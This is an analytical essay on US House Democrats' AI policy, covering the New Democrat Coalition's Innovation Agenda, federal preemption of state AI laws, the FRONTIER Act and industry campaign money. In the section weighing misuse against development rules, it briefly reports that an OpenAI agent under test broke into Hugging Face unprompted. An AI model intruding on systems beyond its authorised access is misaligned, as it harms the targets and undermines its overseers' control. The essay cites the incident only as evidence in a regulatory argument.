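Congress took up some of the task force's recommendations. In April 2025 the House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it the next month. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them when victims ask. It addresses one of the harms the task force had singled out, but the bill had its own sponsors and would very likely have passed without the task force's report. The CREATE AI Act was still waiting for a vote of the full House in late summer 2026.

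On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page framework for AI legislation that called for preemption, meaning federal law would override state laws on the same subject. Valerie Foushee thought the framework did far too little. In *Congresswoman Foushee Blasts White House AI Framework* (2026), published by her office, she said that House Republican leaders had "walked away from the bipartisan work of the House AI Task Force". She argued that Congress should not stop states and cities from protecting consumers and children online while it was stalled. She also said the framework ignored AI's effects on jobs, energy costs and water use.

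The report gives some support to Foushee's argument against preemption. The House task force had recommended studying how existing federal and state rules apply to AI in different sectors, which is much weaker than telling Congress to override the states. But Foushee was not neutral. She had helped write the report, chaired the coalition's AI task force by then, and used the same statement to promote two of her own bills, including the HBCU Artificial Intelligence Research Leadership Act, which concerns historically Black colleges and universities.

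Foushee aimed her charge at the Republican leadership, and it would be unfair to extend it to every Republican on the House task force. Obernolte planned to turn the recommendations into a bill, and he later worked with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Kilmer's old group, on a discussion draft (bill text published for comment before formal introduction). Republicans on the Science Committee voted for the CREATE AI Act in June 2026, three months after Foushee's statement. Party leaders still controlled whether either proposal would reach the floor.

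## The 2025 Innovation Agenda and the disputes over regulating AI

The Innovation Agenda is the closest the coalition has come to explaining how Congress should regulate AI. Sam Liccardo's working group wrote it, and he released it on July 24, 2025, with his two task force chairs, Valerie Foushee and Brittany Pettersen. In *New Dems Release Innovation Agenda to Unleash American Potential* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2025), Foushee said the agenda supported "a federal framework for privacy and technical transparency standards".

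The document covers topics ranging from university research to housing in seven pages, so the AI chapter takes up about one page. It is a platform rather than a bill, and most of its proposals leave many details for Congress to work out.

### The AI chapter

The New Democrat Coalition's *Innovation Agenda* argues that Congress should "define undesirable outcomes" and penalize harmful misuse of AI, such as fraud, deception and invasions of privacy, rather than the tools themselves. If a criminal clones a woman's voice to get money out of her father, the law would punish the criminal, not the company whose model produced the voice.

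They oppose "licensing and registration mandates" and strict regulation of how companies develop models. A licensing rule requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, while a registration rule only requires it to tell the government about itself or its work. They want Congress to support standards for transparency and model testing instead, see how those work, and then build agreement on what to do next.

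Much of the safety work would be voluntary. Developers and the government would talk regularly and agree on shared tests, and companies could try out a model before release without risking a penalty. Universities and agencies with no regulatory power, such as NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would do safety research. The coalition also wants more computing power for universities, AI tools in medicine and lending that work for every racial group, and no new rules that widen the lead of the largest AI companies over smaller ones.

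Two parts of the chapter have since caused most of the disputes. It calls for "uniform federal standards" on privacy and consumer safety, which raises the question of what happens to state laws. It also allows "case-by-case exceptions" for developing models that may themselves be a threat. Its only example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task.

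### Workers and data centers

The agenda's workforce measures are mostly about training and immigration. Employers that commit to hiring would get tax credits for helping community colleges design technology courses. Federal money would go to apprenticeships, on-the-job training and better labor market data. A new visa would admit startup founders, Congress would lift the per-country caps on employment-based visas, and more spouses of skilled immigrants could work.

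The coalition gave no costs or targets for any of these proposals. Retraining people for technology jobs is also risky if AI takes over much of that work, and the agenda has no separate plan for workers who lose their jobs faster than they can retrain.

The 2025 agenda favored data center developers. The coalition wanted faster permits for grid expansion and tax incentives for data centers that use clean energy, emit less and consume less water. It kept those incentives in *New Dems’ American Promise* (2026), its agenda for governing if Democrats won the House, but that document's opening summary also promises to "require data centers to pay for their own energy".

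Under other parts of the 2026 agenda, Congress would change how utilities divide grid costs, and the Energy Department would write a national data center strategy. The coalition also backed the SHIELD Act, a bill from Mike Levin of California to protect families and small businesses from higher electricity costs caused by data centers.

Politics probably contributed to the change. The coalition said household electric bills had risen 13 percent since Trump took office, and Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that attacks on data centers had worked for the Democrats who won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia in 2025. The old and new positions are compatible, since a company could pay in full for its grid connection and still get a tax break for using solar power. Taxpayers would then cover some of the costs that households no longer paid.

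The coalition reprinted the AI chapter word for word in 2026. It listed two AI bills alongside the chapter, the CREATE AI Act and a Foushee bill to bring underrepresented groups into AI research. The list, which the coalition said was not exhaustive, included nothing on the safety of the most capable models.

### Whether to regulate misuse or development

The case for targeting misuse starts with how general these models are. A scammer can fake a bank's notices with the same model the bank uses to write real ones, and the developer often can't tell the two uses apart. Penalizing the scammer doesn't restrict honest users. Rules on development also tend to favor companies that can afford large legal departments, and Congress could easily write technical requirements that are out of date within a year.

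Daniel Castro makes a related political argument in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026). He describes one alliance of progressives and populist Republicans who want to slow AI down, and another of pragmatic members of both parties who want the country to lead in AI and adopt it faster. The Innovation Agenda fits with the second alliance.

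AI systems can cause harm without anyone misusing them. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was testing it and no customer had asked it to do so. Under a law about how people use AI products, there would have been nobody obvious to punish. Penalties after the fact are also a weak deterrent when the damage could exceed anything a company can pay. Targeting misuse therefore works well for voice cloning, but it is poorly suited to models that are dangerous before they are sold.

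The coalition seems to acknowledge this in its exception. The "i.e." before "Artificial General Intelligence" would limit the exception to AGI, though the coalition may have meant "e.g." Either way, somebody has to decide which models qualify, preferably before a company finishes training one. To do that, the government would need to know who is training very large models, have a way to test them or see test results, and be able to act on what it found. The coalition rejects some of these measures elsewhere in the same paragraph.

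The *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, is a good guide to what the exception could require. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and imposes greater duties on larger developers.

A developer counts as "large" if over three years it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it was following the plan. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need outside organizations licensed by the government to assess whether their plans were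 good enough.

Under the bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal company use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would regulate development directly, though only for a handful of companies. The bill is consistent with the coalition's objection to licensing, because it licenses assessors rather than developers, but it conflicts with the objection to registration, because large developers would have to register with a Commerce Department official (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

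The coalition's position looks weaker still now that one of the companies in question is asking for more regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It is hard to argue that such rules would cripple American AI when the head of a leading lab wants them. He could be wrong, or Anthropic could find the rules easier to bear than its smaller rivals would, which is the danger the coalition warned about in its agenda. But thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would exempt most of those rivals.

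Trahan has moved in the same direction. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) describes an update to her bill that would place independent evaluators inside the largest labs, make developers report near misses, and let the government order specific fixes or pause a model. She now calls strong transparency and safety requirements "table stakes".

Foushee has gone beyond the agenda too. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a package that included her provisions on frontier AI safety and independent testing, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (2026). The coalition could fit all of this under its exception without rewriting the agenda, but the exception would then cover the models that matter most.

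### Uniform rules and state laws

The Innovation Agenda never mentions preemption, but it asks for uniformity several times. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A floor would give everyone some protection, but a company could still face different rules in California and Texas. Only a ceiling would make the rules uniform, and it would have to preempt stricter state laws.

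Republicans had already tried to block state AI laws without putting much in their place. The House passed a ten-year ban on such laws in 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. After an attempt to put the ban in a defense bill also failed, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December.

Foushee, as chair of the coalition's AI task force, responded in *New Dem AI Task Force Chair Slams Trump Administration’s Unconstitutional Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2025). She objected that the order exceeded the president's authority, threatened states' broadband funding, and removed state safeguards "without any serious national strategy". She also invited Republicans to help create a federal framework.

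Most of Foushee's objections to the order are consistent with the agenda, since someone can want Congress to write one national standard and still object when a president attacks state laws without a standard to replace them. Her argument that the order "tramples over states' rights" fits less well, because a preemption law passed by Congress would override states too, even if it was constitutional and gave the public something in return. The coalition has not said how much state law it would give up for uniform rules, or what it would want before agreeing to that.

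Trahan and Obernolte released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. The draft would impose duties on the largest developers and, for three years, ban state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. The draft would also "federalize" frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

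The best argument for this trade is that catastrophic risks cross state lines. A company trains one model for the whole country, and one good audit is more useful than several that check slightly different things. The three-year limit would also have forced Congress to revisit the subject. A Republican House probably would not have passed any duties without preemption.

Critics thought the draft bill gave up too much state authority. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the floor on state legislation into a "federal ceiling" just as new harms were appearing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. This is a better test than asking whether someone supports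 preemption, and the draft did poorly on it because it would have blocked some state rules without replacing them.

The Democratic House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the same day. Hakeem Jeffries had set it up in December 2025 to develop party policy, with Foushee, Ted Lieu and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey as co-chairs. In the *House AI Commission Statement on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), the co-chairs said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be the basis for productive dialogue.

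The co-chairs did not mention preemption or any other provision, so their statement does not show that they oppose preemption in principle, and their earlier remarks suggest that they do not. Lieu had told Axios in January that the commission wanted a federal standard, and asked the industry whether it would rather have rules from 17 states or from Congress. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that Lieu later said the rejection "only speaks for itself" and not for party leaders. New Dems were on both sides, since Scott Peters of California, who chaired the coalition's climate and energy working group, helped Trahan release the draft.

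In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Peters said he had backed the draft in order to develop a better bill, and that the FRONTIER Act was the result. Its preemption of state law seems narrower than the draft's. According to the automated summary in PRIA's *HR9925*, states could not create new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or reporting of catastrophic incidents, but could still enforce general laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was still in committee in September.

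Trahan wrote on December 1 that Democrats had won both chambers in the November election, and she praised the state laws as a blueprint for Congress. Her own draft from six months earlier would have replaced some of those laws. Because of that result, Democrats no longer need to offer preemption to get a bill onto the House floor, but they may still need to offer it to win Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

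### Industry money and the Democratic AI commission

Some advocacy groups think the coalition and the commission are too close to the companies they want to regulate. On January 8, 2026, the Revolving Door Project (2026) and 11 other groups wrote to Jeffries that they were disappointed in his choices for the commission. They asked him to appoint members with records of protecting consumers and workers.

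They criticized Gottheimer, a former Microsoft employee, for reportedly owning millions of dollars' worth of the company's stock and for saying that House Democrats were "not against federal preemption bills" with suitable exceptions. They criticized Zoe Lofgren, one of two committee leaders who also sit on the commission, for her technology donors and for opposing a California AI safety bill. They said Lieu had warned against regulating too quickly. They also objected to Foushee's reported role in writing the Innovation Agenda, which they considered friendly to industry.

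Foushee told Axios that the commission would try to make sure "every American shares in the benefits of AI", and she pointed to her work on civil rights and antitrust. Lieu talked about the need for a federal standard. Neither addressed the financial ties. A House Democratic staffer, speaking anonymously, argued that simply condemning data centers would make Democrats look as one-sided as Republicans.

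The groups' description of the agenda is fair but incomplete. The coalition praises the technology industry's "historically enlightened self-interest" and complains about "tech bashing" as an electoral strategy. Liccardo also brought New Dems to his Silicon Valley district to hear what technology companies needed. But the agenda also calls for a consumer privacy law and for platforms that work with competitors' products, two proposals that large technology companies have less reason to like.

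The money became a bigger issue as the election approached. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It favors a national approach to AI rules and opposes policies it believes stifle innovation. By April 2026, it and its affiliates had announced raising more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The venture capital firm a16z and its founders gave all of the $25 million the super PAC raised in the first quarter.

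That month the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) urged five House Democrats to disavow the super PAC's support. They included Liccardo, Gottheimer and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, who later sponsored the FRONTIER Act. In September, the news outlet The Lever published the investigation *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* (Goldstein, 2026). Goldstein reviewed campaign finance records and found that the commission's five members had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors during the 2026 election cycle. He concluded that the spending seemed intended to shape the party's policy.

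These records are good evidence that people in the AI industry wanted these members in office, and donors may well get more of the members' attention. But the records do not show that any member changed a position for money. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, and a member cannot stop a super PAC from spending on their behalf. The timing also makes it harder to argue that money changed the positions in the Innovation Agenda, because the coalition published it about seven months into the two-year cycle and much of the money probably came later.

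The industry's supporters also don't all want the same thing. In May 2026, Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats who had each said that AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The commission's rejection of the June draft is equally hard to interpret. Its members turned down a preemption deal broadly like what the super PAC favors and said it did too little, which would be surprising if donors controlled them. But the draft also included fines of up to $1 million a day for developers, so some companies may have been glad it failed.

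The commission's own policy would be better evidence. In June Lieu promised to give Jeffries a framework by the end of 2026. The co-chairs had already spent two days in May in the San Francisco Bay Area meeting academics, labor experts and others, according to *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). By September Democrats were getting impatient. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jeffries said on television that the commission would produce "an aggressive framework", and that 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

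As of early December, the commission did not appear to have published its framework. Once published, the framework will show whether the commission's members would make the largest developers accept outside testing, let the government stop a dangerous training run, and leave states free to do more.
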